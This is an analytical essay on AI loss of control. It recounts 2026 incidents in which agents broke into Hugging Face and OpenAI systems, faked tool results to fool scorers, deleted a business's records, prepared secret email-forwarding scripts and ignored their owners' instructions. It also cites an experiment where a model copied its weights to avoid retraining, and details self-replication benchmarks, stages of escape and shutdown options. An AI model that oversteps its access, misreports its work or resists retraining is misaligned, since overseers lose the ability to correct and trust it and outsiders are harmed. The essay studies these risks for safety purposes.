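In June, OpenAI still had control but decided not to use it. The on-call staff knew which test was causing the problem and could have ended it. By 8 July, the agents were back on the internet, and nobody who could stop them knew. The alert that led OpenAI to act came more than eight days after internal data was first taken from Hugging Face's servers.

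OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI also claims that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but it is easier to design monitoring to catch an attack when the details of the attack are already known.

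Meanwhile, the agents were learning to falsify records. Wijk and colleagues found tool results that an agent had faked in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These fakes were all small tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer rather than people. Still, investigators rely on the same transcripts to find out what happened, and Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that they missed better fakes.

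### Who ended it, and what harm it did

Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after they got in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to the police. Throughout this time, the company did not know whose agents they were or which model they ran on.

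Hugging Face staff tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker planning one. Staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own computers. An outsider who can stop an agent may still need help to understand what it is doing.

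Hugging Face may also have been a little lucky. A large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues don't know. These included the runs of all the central coordinators they identified.

The agents did real but limited harm, and most of the cost probably came from the clean-up. According to OpenAI, they ran their own commands on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to some private source code, but the change never went into use. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face says the agents reached the content of only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests.

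Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told reporters he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Intent has no bearing on who lost control, though it may matter a great deal to a prosecutor. Schneier, a security technologist, asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under America's main anti-hacking law. He compares the attack to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 after its author released it as an experiment.

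The loss was local because OpenAI could not stop its agents before they did harm, but Hugging Face could shut them out. Hugging Face had a limited form of third-party control. It could keep the agents off its own systems but could not switch them off, and they kept running at OpenAI. The loss was not global by any reasonable standard of time, since the models stayed on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the agents copied the weights elsewhere.

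### Did OpenAI lose its own computers too?

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the AI textbook from which Scherer took his example of misalignment, thinks the damage at OpenAI was worse than this. Hindustan Times quotes him telling its Leadership Summit in November that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". He said the agents that broke into Hugging Face "came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI as well".

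On 19 July, agents gained administrator rights over a cluster, a group of machines that staff manage as one, in OpenAI's research environment. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also opened connections that may have exposed part of the internal system to the public internet.

OpenAI says that the agents that took over the cluster belonged to a different test run from the agents that attacked Hugging Face and used a different model. Russell is therefore wrong, or at least imprecise, about which agents took over the cluster. The two events are connected, because the later agents used key material that the earlier ones had left behind. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack had, however, gained administrator rights over one internal service on 13 July.

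The phrase "a big chunk" is hard to check because OpenAI describes one compromised cluster and several services connected to it without saying how much of its computing power they made up. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or customers' data. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this part of the incident because it was outside their agreed scope, so the only detailed account comes from OpenAI, which has the most to lose from an unfavorable one.

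OpenAI lost control of the cluster locally if operators are allowed only an hour to restore control, but not if they are allowed a day. The agents gained administrator rights but did not lock out the other administrators. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, the agents got much of their deepest access over the next five hours, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. By the next day, responders had started to rebuild the cluster and had removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

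OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but then found one more version still running on 29 July. It is now building a tool to halt tests of a given type across the company, which suggests it had no quick way to do so in July. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if the staff on call don't answer an alert. People would set this limit beforehand, as they did with the five-second pause that stopped the flash crash in the futures market.

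### Anthropic's tests and the UK institute's

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September. In each, according to Hindustan Times, Anthropic had mistakenly given internet access to a model in a security test.

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but reached a real business with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems then installed. An early version of Opus 4.6 entered an outside party's system and read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. An internal research model broke into accounts unrelated to its test, then stopped.

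Anthropic was the responsible operator in all four cases. It could presumably have switched each model off at once if it had been watching closely enough, but it did not do so before the model had affected outsiders, so all four were local losses of control. The research model's case is unusual because the model ended the intrusion itself, without anyone stopping it, which was fortunate for the people whose accounts it had entered.

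In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a milder finding. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes used social engineering, tricking people into giving help or access, to reach their goals. Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two. On the facts that Hindustan Times gives, this was neither a local nor a global loss of control, because a test can bring out bad behaviour without the testers losing control, as long as they can still end it.

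### What came out about OpenAI in the autumn

In early September, after OpenAI's disclosures about Hugging Face, Collins (2026) reported in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that the company's agents had taken over an online forum and that the company had kept quiet about it. Later that month, OpenAI said that its agents had interacted with several American government sites in unexpected ways (Associated Press, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites*, 2026). Its chief executive spoke of an "extensive and ongoing review" of how its agents used the internet during training and testing.

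California sued OpenAI in mid-November. According to Inc. Russia, the state's complaint cites at least 80 incidents, some involving Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The state alleges that OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations that its AI agents had got into their systems, that some of these intrusions exposed employees' personal data, and that most never became public. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says the state is singling it out for a risk that all the large developers share.

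These are allegations, and too few details are public to classify each case. Those in which the agents got into outside systems before OpenAI noticed were local losses of control. If an agent only visited a public web page, there may have been no loss of control, even if the visit was unexpected. OpenAI said nothing about the wiki and was slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face. These are separate failings, but they can affect outsiders in much the same way, because a website's owner can't guard against an agent they haven't been told about.

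On 18 November OpenAI published a case that its monitoring had caught in time. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an internal research model that was supposed to write a document about health and fitness priorities during a training run on 17 October. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary and continues. The summary in this case was accurate, but the agent began looking for a script about vehicle costs, which nobody had mentioned. When it didn't find one, it prepared scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address.

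OpenAI's monitoring found the scripts before they ran, and no email was sent. The case was therefore neither a local nor a global loss of control, though it was a clear instance of misalignment. OpenAI suspects, but says it is not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads.

OpenAI had also stopped a model in time earlier in the year. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff had been trying out a model built for long tasks, that it failed in ways earlier tests had not revealed, and that OpenAI paused access until it had added monitoring. This too was neither a local nor a global loss of control. OpenAI published the post on 20 July, the same day it linked other agents of its own to the attack on Hugging Face.

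### Agents in ordinary use

Most of these incidents happened in training or testing. By late November there were also complaints about agents used for everyday work. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* includes several of these complaints.

Meta's agent, Muse, read private messages that an employee had received on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The employee noticed only when Muse sent a reminder to answer one. More than two dozen posts on Meta's internal network described Muse acting unprompted. Meta called these isolated incidents and blamed several of them on the model making things up. Signal responded with a third-party control, blocking screenshots of its app, but its president, Meredith Whittaker, called this incomplete because an agent might find the same messages in files on the device. If Muse read the messages without permission, this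 was a small local loss of control, because the employee could restrict the agent's access only after it had read them.

NewCore, a firm that sells security for AI agents, reported that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days to get into apps on its employees' accounts. One agent's owner told it four times not to act on its own, but the next morning it tried every app it had ever been connected to. None of the attempts succeeded. NewCore has an interest in making agents sound alarming. The owner could not redirect the agent by talking to it, but the limits on its access still worked, so the case falls short of a local loss even if NewCore's account is accurate.

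### Were some of these only badly set-up tests?

A fair objection is that several of these incidents were mistakes in setting up a test. If Anthropic accidentally connects a model to the internet and tells it to attack a company, and the model attacks the wrong one, it has done roughly what it was told. Anthropic has not lost control in the way it would if the model had broken through a working barrier. OpenAI similarly says that the agents in its own case were running without the safeguards that customers' versions have. In its early experiments, restoring the usual software and instructions could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

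The reply is that control depends on whether people can constrain the system, whatever the reason they can't. Scherer's list of causes of loss of control includes ordinary malfunctions and flawed design. An operator who relies on a barrier that isn't there can't constrain the system, and may find out only when someone else complains. When Opus 4.7 deleted a business's records, the cause was a setting, but that made no difference to the business. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, in its first report in September, also described loss of control in terms of what people can no longer do.

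The reply is right that Anthropic's cases are local losses. As the objection holds, though, they show that a leading developer can set up a dangerous test carelessly, and provide much less evidence about whether agents can escape from a careful one.

The Hugging Face case is different because OpenAI had actually blocked the agents' internet access, and the agents got round the block more than once. OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. The incidents that became public in the autumn make that description harder to accept.

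### Counting incidents

The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK AI Security Institute funds, tries to count such events. It recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the June figure, and more than 1,600 from the start of the year to late August, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the British think tank behind the observatory, counted an average of 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times.

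The observatory collects cases that people have reported publicly on the social network X. Its category is broad and includes systems escaping their users' control, lying to them and ignoring instructions. In some reports an AI system pretended to be the person in charge of it, or imitated a user's writing style to give itself permission. Most incidents did no significant harm, though the researchers say a growing share involve more serious deception.

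Many of these 1,600 cases would not be losses of control in Scherer's sense. A user whose AI lies to her is still in control if she can close the program and undo what it did. The cases are better read as reports of misbehaviour, only some of which will have involved even a brief local loss of control.

The counts also cannot give a rate of incidents per agent, because that requires the number of agents in use. Suppose people ran a million agents in June and four million in July, and posts on X described 150 incidents in June and 300 in July. The count would have doubled while the number of incidents per agent halved. The count also rises when people pay more attention. On 21 July, in the middle of the record 30 days, OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, and anyone whose agent misbehaved that week had a good reason to post about it.

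Incidents that developers find internally don't appear on X unless someone discloses them. The October email scripts, for example, were not public for a month. A single entry can also cover anything from one agent ignoring one instruction to 700 agents attacking a company. The observatory's researchers admit that their data are incomplete, and they want AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents themselves. Calculating a useful incident rate would require the companies to publish both what they found and how many runs they searched. OpenAI could start now, since it has already searched millions of its models' past runs for misaligned behaviour.

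## What it means that no human can regain control

In each of the 2026 incidents, somebody could still cut the agents off. A global loss of control would mean that nobody could, but Scherer's phrase "any human" is ambiguous. It could refer to any one person, any organisation that exists today, or any group that people could form. An AI that no individual or existing organisation could control might still be controllable by a new group.

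### Three readings of "no human"

Suppose the delivery company's route planner has copied itself to data centres in France, Brazil and Japan. Whenever one copy disappears, the other two replace it within a day. No engineer can stop the planner, because nobody has access to all three data centres. The French government can close the French data centre, but it will have a new copy to deal with the next day, and the Brazilian and Japanese governments are in the same position. But if all three governments close the data centres on the same afternoon, the planner stops.

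"No human can control the planner" is therefore true if it means that no single person can, or that no existing organisation can with its current powers and staff. It is false if it means that no coalition could, because three governments acting together could control it.

Global loss of control should mean that no possible coalition can control the system. The definition already covers groups as well as individuals, so it must mean more than that no single person can control the system. A system that no single organisation can control is a serious problem, but people have often solved problems of this kind by making an agreement.

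The coalition reading needs a rule for which coalitions are possible. A sensible rule is to count a coalition if its members could find one another, agree and act within the time allowed, given their actual rivalries. This is stricter than assuming that everyone on Earth would cooperate perfectly, in which case they could do almost anything. It is looser than counting only coalitions with a signed agreement, which would make the coalition reading hardly different from the organisational one.

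Those rivalries could use up much of the time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that the American research organisation RAND ran from spring 2025. Participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack of unknown origin has hit vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading around the world.

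The players thought that stopping rogue agents would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. But if China had launched the attack, they would have wanted to prepare for a confrontation over Taiwan, and they did not think the United States could do both. They could not start building the right coalition until they knew who was responsible. In the scenario, that took a week, which would be too late if the AI had to be stopped in three days.

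This is evidence of what informed people expect, but governments might act differently. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participants' difficulty is still believable, because a government under attack has good reason to suspect its rivals before it suspects a program.

### Time and cost

The answer also depends on the time limit and maximum cost in the definition of control. For example, governments might be able to get rid of the route planner in a year by replacing every computer it has reached, or stop it tomorrow by switching off most of the internet.

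| Time allowed | Cost allowed | Can people stop the planner? |
|---|---|---|
| One week | No major disruption | No |
| One year | No major disruption | Yes |
| One week | Most of the internet | Yes |

All three answers describe the same planner on the same day.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, first divides cases by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Governments need a plan for responding to the first kind, but all they can do about the second is prevent it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly distinguish "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain, though perhaps at great cost, from "strict" loss, which is permanent. They classify cases by severity and by *persistence*, or how hard the harm is to interrupt.

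Their strict category combines permanence with the worst possible severity, such as human extinction. It is better to separate the two, as Gruetzemacher does when he notes that cases in which people can never regain control will vary in severity. Suppose a self-copying program does nothing but send junk mail, and the only way to stop it is to shut down the internet. Nobody would do that, so the program would in practice be beyond human control, even though it would be a nuisance rather than a disaster.

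For a dangerous system, the natural limits are that people must regain control before the harm becomes irreversible, and without doing more harm than the system would. These limits are hard to apply in a crisis, since officials would have to estimate, while the system was still running, when the harm would become irreversible and how large it would be. But they explain why switching off a country's electricity might count as a way of controlling one AI and not another.

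### One company's servers and forty countries

An AI that runs only on one company's servers is relatively easy to shut down, because the company knows where the machines are and a few people can disconnect them. If the staff can't or won't, the power company can cut their electricity. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes shutdown as technically fairly straightforward as long as the AI has not spread beyond data centres.

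If an AI has copies in forty countries, somebody has to find every copy, and all forty governments need the legal power to act. They also have to act at nearly the same time, because any copy they miss can make more. Suppose each country has a 95% chance of catching all its copies in time, independently of the others. The chance that all forty succeed is 0.95^40, or about 13%. Even if each country's chance were 99%, the chance that all forty succeed would be only 67%.

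The true figure could be higher or lower, because the countries' chances would not be independent. Governments would help each other by sharing what they learned, but they might also have the same blind spots.

The calculation assumes that people have to remove every copy, but control only requires that they can constrain the system. If thirty-nine countries remove their copies and the fortieth refuses, the others might be able to cut its network connections. The AI would keep running there but could not reach anyone else. Gruetzemacher accepts this as containment, as long as the AI can no longer operate freely.

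The kind of machine an AI runs on may matter more than the number of countries it has spread to. Barnett and colleagues think it is unclear whether anyone could shut down an AI that had spread widely across personal computers. An AI running in forty data centres in forty countries could be easier to shut down than one running on a million home computers in a single country.

### What people could still do

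*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives three conditions for successfully switching off a dangerous AI: people must identify the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and stop it without creating a greater hazard. Even then, switching off the original system may not undo what it has started. If the route planner has already sent fifty trucks to the wrong towns, they will keep driving after it is switched off.

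Cutting power or network access is the most direct way to regain control. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to operate globally: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. He sorts attacks on them into three levels of severity. The mildest affect at most one data centre. The next level includes closing groups of data centres, breaking up networks and recalling robots. The most severe shut down power or production across wide areas and would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so he would reserve them for an AI that was about to take power from humanity.

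He also distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance. If many AI systems are reacting to one another too quickly, an automatic cut-off can end the problem by disconnecting them, much as the futures exchange's five-second pause did in 2010. An AI that is deliberately resisting will adapt, so the authorities would have to escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they were sure it had worked. Automatic cut-offs are cheap enough to install now, but escalation plans are harder to arrange because they need approval at the highest levels of government.

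Seizing the hardware is less destructive, but it requires knowing where the hardware is. Barnett and colleagues rate tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres as technically ready. Chips that securely report their own location are much further off. Tracing a rogue AI to particular machines might be simple if it had reached only a few data centres, but "effectively impossible" if it had spread to ordinary computers.

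Hosting companies could close the AI's accounts, and police could order the owners of infected machines to hand them over. Banks, cloud companies and online job sites could also check that each customer is a real person, which would make it harder for an AI to rent computers or hire help. These checks work only if most firms make them, since an AI can try another cloud company if one refuses it. Hugging Face found in July that shutting agents out of one firm's systems does not stop them from running elsewhere.

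Governments are not well prepared to organise any of this. Players in Smith and colleagues' exercises wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug but did not have one. They thought the American government had little ability to shut down robots, vehicles and other computer-controlled machines, and noted that it would need help from the manufacturers, some of them abroad.

Stopping the AI once may not be enough, because copies could lie dormant and start again when the power comes back. Gruetzemacher treats removing the threat as a separate step that must come before anyone lifts the restrictions. A standard for control should therefore include how long the system must stay stopped. Replacing the affected network and computers would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but he doubts people would do this unless the damage had already been enormous.

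### RAND's study of last resorts

If an AI had spread around the world and seemed about to cause a catastrophe, a government might consider measures that would otherwise be absurd. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three such measures, chosen because they could have global reach and the United States might be able to carry them out alone and at short notice. He leaves out local steps, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

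| Option | What it would do | Collateral damage | Vermeer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Damage electronics and power grids by exploding nuclear weapons in space | Massive damage to power, communications and computing, with a risk of nuclear war | Probably not viable |
| Internet shutdown | Slow the AI's spread and stop its copies from coordinating | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and other essential services | Very hard to achieve, unlikely to be complete, and would not remove the AI |
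| AI tools | Compete with the rogue AI for computing power, or hunt it down and delete it | Less than the others, but the tools might themselves escape control | Relatively more promising, but highly speculative |

The pulse has the worst balance of harm and benefit. Nobody can predict how much damage it would do, because buildings shield equipment and devices differ in how well they withstand a surge. Vermeer estimates that a strong pulse over a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 nuclear explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake these for a first strike and retaliate. Even if they didn't, the attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt the people fighting it. An AI with shielded machines or good backups might recover before they did.

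Shutting down the internet would be hard because its designers built it to survive failures. Vermeer considers disabling the systems that route traffic, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and the physical junctions and undersea cables. He thinks the directory might be the easier target because only twelve organisations run its central servers, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But people need website names much more than a program does. A capable AI could keep operating by using the numerical addresses directly, while its opponents struggled to communicate with each other.

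The physical connections are too numerous to cut completely. There are more than 1,000 junctions and more than 600 existing or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Gruetzemacher replies that partial disruption could still be useful, though he expects the AI would probably continue to spread.

The first kind of AI tool, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. The second, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find the rogue AI's copies and remove them. It would have to be capable enough to defeat the rogue AI and still remain under human control, and Vermeer suspects that it could not do both. The hunter would have one advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to find its own.

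Vermeer concludes from this that the existing tools may not work, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is extremely important. His pessimism is justified for the question he asked, which is roughly whether one government could quickly stop a widespread AI by itself. This is the organisational reading of "no human". He says much less about whether a coalition could do it, and he expects that planning with other countries beforehand would open up further options. It would be a mistake to cite his study as evidence that humanity as a whole could do nothing.

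These sources are also not fully independent. Vermeer helped write the report on RAND's exercises, and Gruetzemacher, whose framework draws on Vermeer's work, peer-reviewed the study, so their agreement that current preparations are inadequate is closer to one informed opinion than to three.

### Yampolskiy's argument that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a broader argument that applies whatever tools governments have. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) concludes that advanced AI "can't be fully controlled". He repeated the argument in a journal article, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

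He begins with the burden of proof. Computer scientists usually check that a problem has a solution before they invest in looking for one, but he knows of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that people can control a highly capable AI. He then focuses on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. If people could control that, they could presumably control anything easier. He thinks technological progress will eventually force people to try to control such a system.

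He then sets the standard for success, writing that there is "no such thing as partial safety" when human survival is at stake. Drawing on arguments from several fields, he concludes that people can at best hope for safer AI, never AI that is 100% safe, and that this is not good enough.

Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". A perfect off switch would not solve this problem if people could never safely use the AI. He also doubts that simple obedience is desirable. A self-driving car under explicit control would obey an order to stop even in the middle of a motorway, which would endanger its passengers.

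His conclusion is therefore that no method can guarantee safety, meaning that every method fails in some possible situation. Such a situation may never arise, and if one method fails, others may still work. A global loss of control requires that such a situation does arise and that all the methods fail together. For example, the delivery company can't guarantee that none of its drivers will ever steal a parcel, but it can dismiss a driver who does.

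Yampolskiy could fairly reply that a superintelligence, unlike a driver, might be cleverer than the company, the police and the courts combined. But this reply relies on further premises. Two that would help, for which he cites earlier work, are that boxes, off switches and similar restraints are at best temporary, and that humanity will get only one chance at the hardest case. If both are true, a single failure could be final, and the lack of a guarantee becomes much more alarming. But supporting them requires evidence about what such an AI could do and what defences it would face, which a general result about guarantees can't provide.

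The focus on the worst case has a similar limit. Controlling the hardest system would suggest that people could manage the easier ones, but we would learn little about the others from failing to control it. Yampolskiy agrees that some kinds of control may be possible in some situations, and that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable. Today's agents fall between that program and a self-improving superintelligence, and the 2026 incidents show that people can still stop them.

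His claim about partial safety is the least convincing part. Reducing the chance of extinction from 10% to 1% would not make anyone safe in his sense, but it would be one of the most valuable things people have ever done.

### Replies to the claim of impossibility

Yampolskiy quotes an older objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky warned that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone could ever think of, so one counterexample would refute it. He also admitted that when he called something impossible, he usually meant only that he couldn't see how to do it. Yampolskiy says he wants to show impossibility in the stricter sense, by proof. RAND's findings about countermeasures are closer to Yudkowsky's everyday sense, since Vermeer examined three options and thinks others may exist.

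Some later work examines whether people could stop a superintelligence when it tries to do harm, even if they could not guarantee how it would behave. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure in this way. The post points out that such defences, though difficult to build, would also work against an AI that faithfully served a criminal or a hostile state, whereas aligning the AI with its user would not.

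Gruetzemacher develops the idea furthest. He argues that defenders do not have to outsmart a superintelligence if their defences rely on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get round. His examples include robots that will not work without an authorisation code built into their hardware, and power stations that people can shut down by hand. He thinks such measures could make it possible to regain control in cases where it would otherwise be impossible, though doing so would be extremely damaging. Backup power and stocks of food and medicine would limit the damage from a shutdown, making leaders more willing to order one.

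If he is right, whether an AI is beyond human control depends partly on the world around it. A system that would be unstoppable if every power station depended on networked software could be stopped if engineers could still pull a lever. That seems correct, and it is the best answer to Yampolskiy on whether an AI can be stopped, though it doesn't provide the guarantee he wants. Most of the defences don't exist yet, and nobody has tested them against the kind of opponent he has in mind. A superintelligence might also persuade the engineers not to pull the lever.

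## How a local loss could become a global one

An AI agent that had escaped its operators' control would escape everyone's only if it also stayed undetected, obtained computing power and money, kept copies of itself running, survived attempts by hosting companies and governments to remove those copies, and gained so much power that no coalition could reverse its position. If it failed at any of these, somebody could probably still stop it.

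An agent does not have to follow this order, and some routes to a global loss involve no escape. This section covers the steps one at a time because researchers have tested some of them fairly thoroughly and others hardly at all.

### Staying undetected

In July, OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two days before the company cut them off, and OpenAI took another week to realise that the agents were its own. An agent that was copying itself could make many copies in that time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) found that setting up one copy took 30 to 60 minutes in tests. The paper compares this with a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant, which put the median time for a company to detect an intruder at ten days.

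The comparison probably makes an escaped AI look harder to catch than it is. An ordinary intruder can avoid large data transfers and heavy processor use, but the largest model that copied itself in these tests had to move about 119 gigabytes of files to each new machine and then use that machine's processors heavily. However, big transfers are routine at AI companies, and the agents moved the files in several ways, so defenders could not rely on looking for one pattern.

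The best defence at this stage is to limit each agent to the resources and permissions its task requires, which Stix and colleagues recommend. The delivery company's route planner needs maps and the drivers' phone numbers, but it doesn't need to open accounts or install software. If it can't do those things, it is much less likely to escape unnoticed. Monitoring also helps if someone acts on the alerts, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in June.

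Monitoring would be less useful against a model that hid its abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Some models can do this when told to, occasionally without being detected by an automated monitor. The institute searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for unprompted sandbagging and found none, though it says its monitor could have missed some cases.

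### Obtaining computing power and money

Every copy of an AI needs a computer with suitable chips. Air and colleagues estimate that renting the hardware for one of their smaller models costs $1 to $2 an hour. At that price, running one copy would cost $24 to $48 a day, and running 10,000 would cost $240,000 to $480,000. An escaped agent would have to earn or steal the money, or break into other people's machines instead.

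At least one agent has tried something like this without authorisation. Hindustan Times reported that in December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model noticed it trying to mine cryptocurrency, which means using computers to earn digital money.

RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, measures the skills an AI model would need to replicate itself. The tests cover obtaining a model's weights, getting computing power, copying the model onto a new machine, and keeping access to that machine. One test requires the model to pass the kind of identity check that banks use, and another requires it to buy computing power from a cloud company.

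The institute has reported progress on 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by the summer of 2025. Models did best at getting money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access afterwards.

These are simplified tasks in a controlled setting, and an agent that scores well on separate tasks may still fail to complete the whole sequence. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would get through all four only 13% of the time, if the stages were independent. But if it could try the whole sequence ten times without anyone noticing, it would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also cautions that even a perfect score would not show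 that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

Identity checks seem to have been a real obstacle until recently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, concluded in February that models could not reliably pass the checks that cloud companies require. But these checks don't stop an agent that breaks into machines instead of renting them, and models are quickly getting better at hacking. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models then exceeded that trend.

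### Keeping copies running

METR described this danger in 2024 as *rogue replication*, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. At the time it was mostly a forecast, because the leading models could not complete every step. The models have since improved, but developers have loosened their rules on replication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate no longer delays its release. METR has meanwhile turned to "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission inside AI companies. *Landmark new METR report*, from 80,000 Hours, discusses these deployments.

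Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran what they believe is the first test of the whole sequence, in which an agent had to break into another machine and set up a working copy of a model there.

| Model running the agent | Runs that produced a working copy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% |
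| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The figures leave out runs in which the model refused to take part. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it succeeded in only 15% of all its runs.

The Claude and GPT agents in the table copied a Qwen model, whose weights anyone can download, so the 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't measure how often it can copy itself. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the agents' own weights, which an agent would have to steal before it could copy itself. Good security at the developers is therefore one of the strongest safeguards against this step, though it can't help with models that are already public.

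Qwen3.6-27B copied itself, and its copies made more copies. After a single instruction, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it.

These machines were easy targets because each had one simple flaw and no further defences, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main difficulty outside the laboratory would be finding machines that are powerful enough, reachable and badly protected, since few computers on the internet have the right chips. Later copies also did worse than the original. With the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first machine to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, although those machines had different flaws. At success rates of 6% to 9%, a copy would need 11 to 17 attempts on average to produce another.

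A population of copies can succeed despite that failure rate if its members keep trying. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers released an AI-driven worm into an isolated test network. Any single agent's attacks were prone to fail, but the surviving copies could keep returning to difficult targets until one attack worked.

An agent that can replicate won't necessarily do so unasked. The UK institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, but other researchers have provoked attempts. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would soon be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its own weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Developers could create similar conditions by accident, much as OpenAI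 did with the conditions for the July attack.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes limiting the spread of agents by law, through a register of permitted copies. The software that connects an agent to the outside world would refuse to act for unregistered copies, and registered agents might have to report them. Agents copy themselves too fast for anyone to approve each copy, so people would set the rules beforehand. This could control the agents that ordinary businesses use. But a copy on a hacked server does not need the software that checks the register, so the scheme would hinder it only if most of the firms it dealt with demanded proof of registration.

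### Surviving removal

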